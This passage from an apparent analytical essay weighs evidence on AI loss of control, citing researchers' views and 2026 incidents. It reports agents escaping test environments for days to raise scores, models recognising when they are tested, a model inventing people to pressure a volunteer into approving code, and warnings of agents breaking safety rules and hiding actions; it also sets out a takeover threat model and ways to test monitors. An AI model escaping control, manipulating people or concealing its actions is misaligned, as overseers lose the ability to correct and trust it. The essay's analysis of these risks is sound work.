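Control therefore depends on several imperfect safeguards at once. Geiping pointed out that air travel does too, and passengers hardly notice. But AI is harder to safeguard in this way, because models can learn to recognise when they are being tested, and what holds for one model may not hold for the next.

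### From an escaped agent to a threat to humanity

The last step has the least evidence behind it. Geiping said that none of the incidents of the previous two months had caused any damage. That slightly understated the damage, because detektor.fm's *Hugging-Face-Vorfall* reports that the attack put one of Hugging Face's systems out of action. Nobody was hurt, but Schüßler concludes in *Ein Hochrisiko-Experiment, dessen Ausgang niemand kennt* that the same failure of control could happen in far more sensitive places.

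A run of harmless incidents is weak evidence of safety. Suppose there had been ten escapes and none had caused serious damage. If each had a 26 per cent chance of causing such damage, we would still see this result about one time in 20. The ten escapes would also be weak evidence about stronger models.

But it does not follow that extinction is likely. To threaten humanity, a system would have to keep running for a long time outside anyone's control, obtain money and computers, withstand states' efforts to shut it down, and have a way to kill people on a vast scale. The agents of 2026 met only part of the first condition, by running outside anyone's control for a few days to improve a test score.

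Kersting told the Science Media Center that knowing how to do something is not enough. A system can explain how to bake a pizza but has no oven, and a model that understood how a biological weapon works would still have no hands. This is a better argument than his pizza remark of 2023, because it identifies a real obstacle and a place for traditional regulation, such as laboratory controls. But the argument is incomplete, because a system with an email account can get people to act for it. In the British institute's test that summer, a model invented people to pressure a volunteer into approving a piece of code. The attempt failed, and persuading someone to approve code is very different from persuading them to help with mass murder.

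A United Nations panel to which Pirker belongs has warned that current training methods could produce agents that pursue their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Versions of the rule-breaking and concealment have already occurred in tests. These incidents make loss of control more plausible than it was in 2023, but nobody can calculate a probability of extinction from them. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent and a sceptic's one in a million are both still judgements, and the incidents should raise both estimates without making them agree.

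### What should change people's minds

Geiping's lost model would be the clearest evidence against the sceptics. If a system copied itself to outside computers and ran there for weeks despite attempts to remove it, sceptics could no longer explain this only as a badly secured test. They should also change their minds if agents repeatedly got out of environments that independent experts had judged secure beforehand, or if a model resisted correction when its task gave it no reason to. The source of the aim matters because a model that protected itself across many unrelated tasks would be very different from one that cheated for points.

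People who expect a loss of control should become less worried if much stronger models spent a year or two in properly secured tests, with independent observers, and stayed within their limits. Testers could also check the monitoring by secretly planting harmful actions among millions of ordinary ones and publishing how many the monitors found. If the monitors caught nearly all of them, and kept doing so as the models improved, the control step would look much weaker. A long plateau in METR's measurements, on tasks hard enough to show one, would count against the capability step.

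One more escape from a carelessly built test environment should move neither side much, because both already expect it.
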